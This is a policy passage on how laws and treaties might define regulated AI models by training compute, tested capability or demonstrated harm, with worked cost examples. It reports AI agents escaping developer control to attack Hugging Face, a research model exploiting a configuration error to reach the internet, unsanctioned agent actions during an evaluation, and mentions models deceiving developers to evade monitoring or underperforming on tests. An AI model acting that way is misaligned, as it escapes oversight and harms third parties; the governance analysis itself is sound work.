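Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds with a margin of safety, so that precautions begin before a model is dangerous. The margin should depend on how fast models improve and how often evaluators test them. If an ability doubles every *d* months and evaluators test every *t* months, it can grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) between tests. AISI reports that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. If that length doubles every four months and evaluators test every six, the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If models became dangerous once they could complete tasks that take an expert 24 hours, the threshold should be no higher than about 8.5 hours.

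A margin makes the definition more over-inclusive, but it can also give useful warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold. This is a good result for a threshold with a margin, provided the company acts on the warning.

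Repeated testing helps with late results and with improvements after release. Evaluators can test a model at intervals during training, again before release, and whenever better tools appear. Automated tests are cheap enough to repeat, since even GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost only $429. Testing also has risks. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

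Repeated testing works less well once a developer has published a model's weights. Toh and Jain argue that testing the original model reveals little about the versions other people make from it, and cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Before release, evaluators can allow for this by testing the model with its safeguards removed and with further training. But the developer cannot recall the published weights if somebody later finds a better way to draw out a dangerous ability.

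A company that tests its own product has a conflict of interest. Outside evaluators address this, but their access is often narrow. For its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could use the model for ten business days, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could review and edit the text, though METR approved the final version. METR has still publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

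An international agreement would need evaluators that rival governments both trust. Toh and Jain suggest that national AI safety institutes certify which tier a model belongs to, using criteria from a shared standards body. Governments have begun to cooperate on testing. An international network of government evaluators met in Seoul in 2026 to work on common methods, and AISI and its American counterpart have jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Running the same tests on a model that its developer keeps private would require the developer's cooperation or a treaty that gave inspectors access.

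## Defining AI models by the harm they have caused

Victims will often notice when a model harms them, even if its developer has kept outside testers away from it. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. A rule based on demonstrated harm would start from an event like this, regardless of the model's training compute or test scores.

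### Bans, reports, recalls and lawsuits

Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

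Suppose a company trains a sales chatbot by rewarding it for each sale, and the chatbot starts telling elderly customers that their bank will close their accounts unless they buy insurance. Nobody at the company planned this, so a ban that depended on the objective might not apply. The word "effect" makes the chatbot easier to cover, although lawyers could still argue about whether a technique nobody chose is "purposefully" manipulative. Regulators do not have to wait until someone is harmed, because likely harm is enough.

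Other provisions require developers to report harm. Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
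- serious harm to property or the environment

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January, mainly address much larger harms. Both define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025; New York State Senate, *§ 1420. Definitions*, 2026). Earlier versions of both bills used 100 people (California State Assembly analysis; Kiowa County Press, *California, New York could become first states*), and neither number corresponds to any natural boundary.

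New York's law requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", and California's list is very similar:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- people lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

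Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and 72 hours in New York. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York allows only 24 hours.

A government can also order a company to withdraw a model. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a provider that refuses. The Commission does not have to show that the model has hurt anyone, but an incident would be strong evidence for a recall. California has no such power yet, but its governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies in September 2026 to develop recommendations on "kill switches" (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

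A court deciding liability examines what a company did and does not need to define a class of models. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, relying on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Such laws can cover harms that no legislature foresaw, but they give developers little advance notice of which precautions are enough. A California scheme for voluntary audits helps only a little because, as Moses notes, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability.

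### Which events count

Officials applying a rule based on harm must first establish that an event happened and was severe enough. The table applies the EU and New York definitions to four hypothetical events, assuming that each model is large enough to be covered by both laws.

| Event | Serious incident in the EU | Critical safety incident in New York |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives a pharmacist the wrong dose and a patient dies | Yes | No, since nobody lost control of the model |
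| An agent ignores an order to stop and destroys equipment worth $200 million | Yes | No, since nobody was hurt and the damage is under $1 billion |
| An agent escapes its developer's control and does $2 billion of damage in one attack | Yes | Yes |
| A model tricks its developer into switching off a monitor, but harms nobody | Probably not | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

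The phrase "single incident" excludes harm spread across many incidents. If a model gave a fatal dose to one patient in each of a thousand hospitals, a thousand people would die without any one incident reaching the threshold of 50. This is defensible for a law about catastrophes, but a model can do a great deal of harm through small, repeated errors.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much depends on where a law sets its severity threshold. An attack on a software company can be alarming and expensive without injuring anyone or costing $1 billion. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) explains that the attack was reportable under the EU AI Act,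 although future incidents may not be.

### The November 2026 outages

Officials must then connect the harm to a particular model, which can be much harder than showing that something went wrong. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, computer failures disrupted Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and a classified network at the US National Security Agency (NSA). A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also stopped takeoffs nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. People soon suspected AI, and Mathis (2026) reported panic buying in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*

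*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said that AI was not the cause. If a treaty had required governments to suspend any model that caused a national disruption, officials would have been under pressure to act that week without good evidence about which model to suspend, if any.

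At least one case had an indirect link to AI. AI had recently helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency described the work as scheduled routine maintenance.

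Lawyers often start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the supposed cause, which is known as the "but for" test. If Clayton is right, AI may pass this test. Without AI, researchers might not have found the flaws in October, and the NSA might not have been installing those patches on 17 November. But the same is true of the programmers who wrote the faulty code and the staff who installed the patches. Restricting the AI model would also have been a strange response, because the flaws would still have been there for attackers to find.

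A rule therefore needs to exclude remote causes. The EU's phrase "directly or indirectly" excludes very few, although an outage would also have to be serious and irreversible to count as disruption of critical infrastructure. New York's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as theft or murder; or by evading control. Finding a software flaw for people to repair is none of these. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

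It is easier to prove that a model caused harm when it acted directly, as in the attack on Hugging Face, but the best evidence is usually in the developer's records, which can show which model was running, what instructions it had and what it did. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigations. No court has yet ruled on this accusation. A rule based on harm would work much better if developers had to keep detailed logs and hand them over after an incident. Even then, investigators might struggle if an agent used several models, or if the developer had updated the model since the incident.

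### Copies and successors

Suppose investigators prove that a model broke into a hospital's network and caused several deaths. Restricting only the copy that did it would be pointless, because identical copies could do the same thing. It would be like forfeiting one cart under the old deodand rule and ignoring an identical cart. A rule based on past harm therefore has to cover a class of models.

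The narrowest class would contain only exact copies of the model's files. Officials could identify these with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file almost certainly produces a different hash, so a developer could escape the rule by slightly altering one of the model's billions of parameters.

A wider class would include every model made by further training the original. This would cover small alterations, but it is already a structural definition, because it depends on how a model was built. It would also miss a successor that the developer trained from scratch, even if the new model was better at breaking into networks. To include the successor, the rule would need another description, such as a structural one ("trained with at least as much compute") or a functional one ("able to complete the same cyber range"). Officials can conclude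 from the harm that a class is needed, but they need a structural or functional description to set its limits.

Similarly, overdose deaths helped the DEA list individual fentanyl analogues, but it needed a structural definition to control the ones nobody had sold yet.

American laws on AI incidents include a structural definition. New York's law counts an incident only if it involves a "frontier model", so the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP applies here too. If a smaller model helped somebody kill 60 people, the deaths would not count as a critical safety incident. Companies organise their compliance around the same classes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers frontier models as California's law defines them and "general-purpose models with systemic risk" under the EU AI Act, and both categories depend heavily on training compute.

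### OpenAI's September pause

A rule can also respond to a near miss, when a model does something dangerous but harms nobody. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after its monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI then investigated and closed the gap.

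ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that the company had also paused some training in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. In September it stopped before there was another victim.

The September pause also illustrates the problem of defining a class. OpenAI paused work because one research model had reached the internet, but it chose which models to include by capability. The pause covered its "most capable" models, presumably because other models might have exploited the same error.

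OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a more automatic version of this response. The company now trains research models without live internet access. If one gets online anyway, the monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the work. Staff can also order a job to halt, and the system can then stop the model's output within 35 seconds. Internet access is a good trigger because it is easy to define and a computer can detect it, while a trigger such as "behaved dangerously" would be much harder to automate.

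A near miss gives earlier warning than actual harm, but somebody has to judge what might have happened, which brings back part of the forecasting problem. Near misses are also easier to hide. Hugging Face had every reason to report an attack on its own systems, whereas only OpenAI could see a research model get past its network barriers. OpenAI also chose when to pause and for how long. A law based on near misses would need to specify which events count and give inspectors access to the monitoring records.

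### Waiting for harm

The best argument for acting on harm is that it leaves less doubt about what a model can do. Evaluators may disagree over whether a model that successfully attacked a practice network could do the same to a real one, but not after it has done so. Officials also don't need a forecast like the one behind Anthropic's announcement about faster AI research. False alarms should be rare as long as investigators identify the cause correctly, although the November outages show that the public may blame AI long before investigators find the cause.

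Harm also makes restrictions easier to defend politically. Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, but after the incidents of summer 2026 he ordered new rules that revived parts of it (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, even OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026). The company may also have had commercial reasons, since stricter rules would bind its competitors.

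The most serious objection is that some harm is irreversible. Nobody can recall a virus once it has spread around the world, so a treaty that restricted models only after they had helped to start a pandemic would have failed in its main purpose. A clean record is also poor evidence that a model won't cause a rare disaster. A model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of going ten years without causing one. Developers usually replace models much sooner, so nearly every model this dangerous would still have a clean record when it was replaced.

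Defining models by the harm they have caused is more practical when the harms are frequent and smaller. If a model answers ten million medical questions a day and gives a dangerous answer to one in a million, it will give about ten dangerous answers daily. Investigators could collect useful evidence within weeks, and the developer could fix the model before the total harm became very large.

Under-reporting makes any record less reliable. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026). If that is true, the company's disclosures covered at most 35% of its incidents. Companies have an incentive to under-report, because reporting an incident invites restrictions and legal action. Under New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), incident reports are exempt from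 public records requests. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking what they report. American aviation offers a stronger incentive, because pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty.

Recalls also fail for models with published weights. A government could order websites to remove the files and make it illegal to use them, but it would have no list of the people who had already downloaded them. It would therefore learn of the danger, through the harm, only after the most effective remedy was no longer available.

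### Using incidents to correct other thresholds

Incident records are more useful if regulators use them to check their other definitions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model staff were using for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used these failures to develop new tests. Tests based on past incidents can help evaluators recognise the next dangerous model earlier.

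SB 53 applies the same idea to law. It is meant to generate evidence for later rules, easing what Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, calls an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may lock in ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. California's technology department may also advise the legislature on changing which developers the law covers, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

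However, these records can correct a compute threshold in only one direction, because California and New York require incident reports only for models above it. If hundreds of those models never caused trouble, officials would have some reason to raise the threshold. But if models below it caused serious harm, these laws would not require their developers to report it, and officials might not learn that the threshold was too high. New York's new office also accepts reports from the public, but its definition of an incident covers only those involving frontier models. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring incident reports for much smaller models than the ones they restrict, since filing a report costs a developer far less than complying with a ban.

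## Choosing a definition to fit its legal consequence

Drafters need to decide what a law will do to the models it covers before they choose how to define those models. A reporting duty burdens developers much less than a ban does, so a definition that is too broad for a ban may still be good enough for reporting. If the law has to apply before training starts, the definition cannot depend on the results of testing the model.

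### The three definitions compared

| | Training compute | Tested capability | Demonstrated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| When membership becomes clear | Before training, from the planned run | Usually after training, once evaluators have finished | After the harm and an investigation |
| Who can check it | The developer, the owner of the chips, and inspectors | The developer, and outsiders with access to the model | Investigators, usually with the developer's logs |
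| Typical false alarms | Large models that have no dangerous ability | Models that cheat in a test, or succeed only in a simulation | Models that people wrongly blame for a failure |
| Typical misses | Small models that learned from large ones, and models that somebody improved after training | Models that evaluators tested badly, or that performed below their ability | Every dangerous model that has not hurt anyone yet |
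| How fast it dates | Quickly, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling | The threshold can last, but the tests may run out within months | Hardly at all, though each finding matters less once the developer replaces the model |

The table leaves out intended use, because a general-purpose model has no particular use for officials to check.

From structure to function to effect, the evidence relates more directly to the danger but becomes available later. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call compute a very crude proxy for risk but still think it is the best measure for a first selection. This is partly because a company that rents out chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. An outsider needs access to the model itself to check a capability.

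### Two hundred invented models

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the choice of definition depends on its legal consequence. Suppose there are 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, and a government considers three rules.

| Rule | Models flagged | Dangerous models among them | False alarms | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 30 | 8 | 22 | 2 |
| Capability test | 12 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
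| Harm | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Suppose each false alarm carries a penalty of 1, and each dangerous model carries a penalty of 10 if the rule misses it or finds it only through the harm it does. The compute rule's total penalty is then 22 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 42, and the capability test's is 3 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 13. The harm rule's is 10 × 10 = 100, because the two models it finds have already done harm, so they count too.

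The capability test has by far the lowest total, but only because the calculation adds nothing for finding a danger after training instead of before. Somebody might steal the model before the evaluators finish. If each dangerous model found only after training adds another 5, the capability test's total rises to 13 + 9 × 5 = 58, and the compute rule then has the lowest total.

A false alarm with a weight of 1 might be an unnecessary report. If the law bans the models it covers, a false alarm does much more damage, because a company loses a harmless product. If each false alarm has a weight of 3, the total is 22 × 3 + 20 = 86 for the compute rule and 3 × 3 + 10 + 45 = 64 for the capability test, so the test is again the better choice.

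| Assumptions | Compute | Capability test | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm costs 1, late discovery costs nothing extra | 42 | 13 | 100 |
| False alarm costs 1, late discovery costs 5 | 42 | 58 | 100 |
| False alarm costs 3, late discovery costs 5 | 86 | 64 | 100 |

The models and the rules are the same in every row, but the best definition changes because it depends on when regulators need an answer and what happens to the models they flag.

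With late discovery weighted at 5, the capability test has a lower total than the compute rule once a false alarm is weighted above about 1.8. If late discovery is weighted above about 7.4, the compute rule has the lower total even for a ban. MIRI's draft treaty rests on a belief that would justify a high weight. If nobody can contain a dangerous model once it exists, finding it after training is almost as bad as missing it. At a weight of 10, the capability test would total 109, against 86 for the compute rule. People who agree about how well compute predicts danger may therefore still disagree about MIRI's proposal, because they differ on whether a late discovery is useful.

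Heim and Koessler reach a similar conclusion without numbers. They recommend attaching light and reversible duties to crude proxies, and burdensome or irreversible ones to better proxies. They also think stricter duties generally call for higher thresholds. They would let compute alone trigger some precautions, such as guarding a model's weights against theft, provided the developer can drop them if tests show the model is safe. Raman and colleagues likewise consider compute most useful as an initial metric, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny.

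Other laws already work this way. Heim and Koessler cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. The number of users is a poor measure of how harmful a platform is, but a mistake only means that a harmless platform has to write an assessment.

Compute can also matter where no statute sets a threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that a court in a negligence case could treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm. Compute would then be one piece of evidence among many, so a misleading figure would do less damage than it would under a ban based on a compute threshold.

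### Kaplow on rules and standards

A compute threshold is a rule, like a speed limit, whereas a law against training "unreasonably dangerous" models would be a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. A rule usually costs more to write, because officials have to work out its content in advance. A standard usually costs more to apply, because people trying to comply, and the courts that later judge them, have to work out what it requires. Precise rules are therefore worth the drafting cost when there are many similar cases, since officials work out the content once and it doesn't have to be worked out again for each case.

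In its simplest form, a rule is cheaper overall if

number of cases > extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per case

If a precise rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard but saves $50,000 each time someone applies it, the savings cover the extra cost after 40 cases.

There are far fewer frontier models than cars or knives. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the number of publicly available models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 in April 2025. The models also differ in their abilities and in how people use them. Kaplow's argument therefore seems at first to favour a standard, with experts examining each model and deciding what to do about it.

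That conclusion seems right for capability but not for compute. A precise capability rule takes a lot of work to write, because drafters have to specify the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts. It may also need rewriting once models pass every test, and the work only helps with cases that arise before then. A set of tests that lasts a year and applies to 30 models is used in 30 cases, while English police have used the same three-inch limit for pocketknives since 1988. A compute threshold takes unusually little work for a rule because its main content is a single number. Officials have to define what counts as an operation and revise the number, but they don't have to design a new cyber range each time.

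Kaplow's other argument applies even when there are few cases. People are more likely to act on a rule than on a standard when they can easily find out what the rule requires. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024. A developer deciding whether to spend that much can compare the planned run with a compute threshold, but under a standard can only guess how officials will judge the finished model.

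The number of cases is also rising. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (median 165), and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ (median 81). Their count covers released models from every country, including some that EU law would not reach, but individual examination will still become much harder. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the unit stayed that size, the median forecast for the 10²⁵ threshold would leave it with between four and five models per person.

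A threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the regulator's workload steadier. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would add 14 to 16 models a year. But developers would find it harder to predict whether the rule would cover their models, because they would have to guess how much compute their competitors were about to use.

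Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. Much of the over-inclusiveness that rules are known for comes from their simplicity, and a drafter can add detail in advance. The American definition of "specially designed" is a complicated rule, with six releases for screws, shared parts and other items. The 2023 US executive order added a little detail to its compute threshold by setting a much lower figure, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Each refinement makes a rule fit the danger better, but takes more work to write and gives developers more to check.

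### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses a rule to pick out models for attention and a standard to decide whether they are "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose providers owe additional duties. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which officials assess with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

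Training compute appears only in the article's second paragraph, in the presumption about models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The legal target is therefore capability, and compute is accepted as evidence of it unless someone rebuts the presumption. Courts in many countries similarly presume that a person missing for seven years is dead, and the presumption fails if the person turns up. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and risks. By that test, a threshold that no longer predicts them well needs changing.

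Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company that plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will cross the threshold, even if it is using old methods and expects the model to be far behind the best ones. When it notifies the Commission, the company may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The company has the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that it finds insufficiently substantiated.

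The Commission's guidelines limit the arguments a provider can make from a model's "specific characteristics". According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the provider must base its case on the model's capabilities, so it could not argue, for example, that a very able model is safe because only a few hospitals use it. This requirement is awkward for a company that notifies before training, because it has no model to test and would have to predict the model's abilities from those of smaller ones.

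The Act can also cover models below the threshold. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and finds that it matches the most advanced ones, it must notify the Commission, because the duty follows from capability. If the developer does not notify it, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation no sooner than six months after it was made, and must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class, so a business that builds on a model can check whether it is listed.

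Heim and Koessler think the Act mostly uses compute as they recommend, because the presumption leads mainly to notification, testing and incident reports. The Act also requires providers to reduce systemic risks, which can be expensive. They argue that the code of practice, which explains how to comply, should make risk-reduction measures depend on test results.

The design relies on the Commission to maintain both the compute threshold and the criteria for systemic risk. In an internal note from early 2026, the Commission made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities but put off work on the criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Starting with the threshold makes sense, since it covers more models every month. But officials need the criteria to deal with dangerous models below the threshold, and revising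 the threshold won't bring all of those models above it.

### A treaty in three layers

An international agreement could go further and use a different definition for each legal consequence, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does when it uses schedules of chemicals for inspections and intended purpose for the ban. One possible arrangement follows.

| Consequence | Definition | What it involves | What a mistake costs |
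|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration and inspection | Training compute above a set figure | The developer declares the run in advance, protects the weights and admits inspectors | Paperwork and a visit |
| Restriction | Tested capability above a threshold | The developer may not publish the weights and must limit who can use the model | Lost sales until a new test |
| Prohibition | A forbidden purpose | Nobody may build or use any model for that purpose | A false accusation of a grave breach |

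Training compute is a suitable basis for requiring declarations because inspectors need to know about a run before it starts, and because a declaration does little harm to a developer whose model turns out to be safe. There is also some international agreement on the metric. The EU and several American states use it, and Heim and Koessler report that an early draft of a Chinese AI law included it among the criteria for "critical AI".

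Purpose is a good basis for a prohibition because it exempts everyone with a legitimate aim, and a forbidden purpose, such as making a biological weapon, does not go out of date as algorithms improve. Purpose is hard to prove, but officials would need to prove it only in a few serious cases.

Suppose the treaty requires developers to declare models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibits using AI to make biological weapons. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP must be declared and tested, and its developer can then release it if it shows no dangerous ability. Another model trained with the same amount of compute stays restricted because it can break into well-defended networks. A third model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, doesn't have to be declared, but a group that uses it to grow a virus as a weapon breaks the prohibition.

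If the invented example includes the first layer, evaluators test only the 30 models above the compute threshold. They find 7 of the 8 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 3 harmless ones. A needless declaration counts as a loss of 1 and a needless restriction as a loss of 3. Late discovery counts as 1 instead of 5, because developers protect declared models from the start. The total loss is 22 + 9 + 30 + 7 = 68, slightly worse than the 64 for the capability test alone. But the 64 assumes that testing all 200 models adds nothing to the loss. If each test adds 0.2, using both layers gives the lower total.

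| Design | Total if tests are free | Total if each test costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban by compute alone | 86 | 86 |
| Restriction by capability, testing all 200 models | 64 | 104 |
| Declaration by compute, then testing 30 models | 68 | 74 |

The layered design saves money on tests but misses three dangerous models, more than either of the other two designs. It restricts a model only if the model exceeds the compute threshold and then fails a safety test, so it misses dangerous models that fall below the threshold as well as those that pass the test.

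### Gaps between the layers

Those misses are the most obvious weakness of a layered treaty. For example, a small model that learned from a much larger one might be able to break into networks, even though its developer sells it as a coding tutor. None of the three layers would cover it, because it is too small to declare, nobody tests it, and its developer has no forbidden purpose.

Specialised models may fall into the same gap. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools for particular biological tasks, such as predicting protein shapes, need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. They are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for these tools, because data quality matters more and many laboratories could afford to train one.

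Joining the layers with "or" would solve part of the problem. The treaty could require developers to declare any model they learn has crossed the capability threshold, whatever its size, as the EU does. This relies on developers to test their models and report honestly, so it would not help with the coding tutor if its developer never tested it.

Negotiators could also set the declaration threshold well below the level at which they expect danger. Heim and Koessler suggest setting it about ten times lower, because techniques applied after training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would roughly double the number of models above it at the end of 2028, from 81 to 165. Covering the extra models would be a modest burden if developers only had to declare them,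 but a large one if the models were banned.

Duties that begin only when a company sells a model would leave another gap, because developers use some of their most capable models internally for months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU Act may cover models that a company never releases. A treaty could avoid uncertainty about whether unreleased models are covered by making the training run trigger its first duty.

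Accidents are the hardest gap to close. A prohibition based on purpose doesn't cover a well-meaning developer who loses control of a very powerful model, and the capability tests may come too late. Negotiators who take that danger seriously could add a second, much higher compute threshold above which nobody may train a model, as two of the treaty proposals do. This ban would block some harmless models, but if the threshold were high enough, it would affect only a few very large companies. MIRI would reply that nobody knows how high the threshold can safely be set.

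### Disputes over rebuttal

When developers can rebut a presumption based on a model's size, the dispute shifts to the model's abilities, which are harder to measure. Every company slightly above the threshold has a reason to attempt a rebuttal, and it holds most of the evidence. If officials have to examine each claim in detail, the rule saves much less work than intended.

Article 52 deals with much of this by placing the burden of proof on the developer. If the developer's argument is unconvincing, the model stays in the class, and the Commission does not have to show that it is dangerous. Some harmless models will therefore stay in the class, which is acceptable if the consequence is testing and reporting but much less so if it is a ban.

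Between governments, the burden of proof also determines what happens in a deadlock. Suppose American inspectors think a Chinese model is dangerous and Chinese inspectors disagree. If the model stays in the class until both sides agree to release it, China cannot get its own company's model released by refusing to agree, but the United States could block a harmless competitor indefinitely. A treaty might therefore let inspections continue throughout a dispute but end the more burdensome restrictions after, say, 90 days unless agreed tests supported them. The time limit would be a compromise between the risk of releasing a dangerous model and the risk of blocking a harmless one.

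### Checking capability from outside

Restrictions based on capability work only as well as their tests, and developers still control much of the testing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complains that the EU's AI Office enforces definitions it has little power over. Companies partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and the law does not require them to disclose that these were choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would help outsiders compare two companies' results, but it would not show whether either company had tested well.

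Regulators can also run tests themselves. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. It is too early to tell whether a small office can use these powers well enough to dispute a company's claims about its own model.

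An international inspectorate would have a harder task, because a government that lets foreign inspectors test its best models risks revealing trade or military secrets. Inspectors could run agreed tests on the developer's premises so the weights never left the building, but they would still learn what the model could do. They could verify compute with far less access, which is another reason to build the first layer before the second.

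Even a first layer has uncertain political support. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU backs it, but the United States, where several leading developers are based, opposes international regulation, arguing that it would slow innovation. Without American participation, the body could collect declarations from its members but would have no right to inspect many of the largest training runs.
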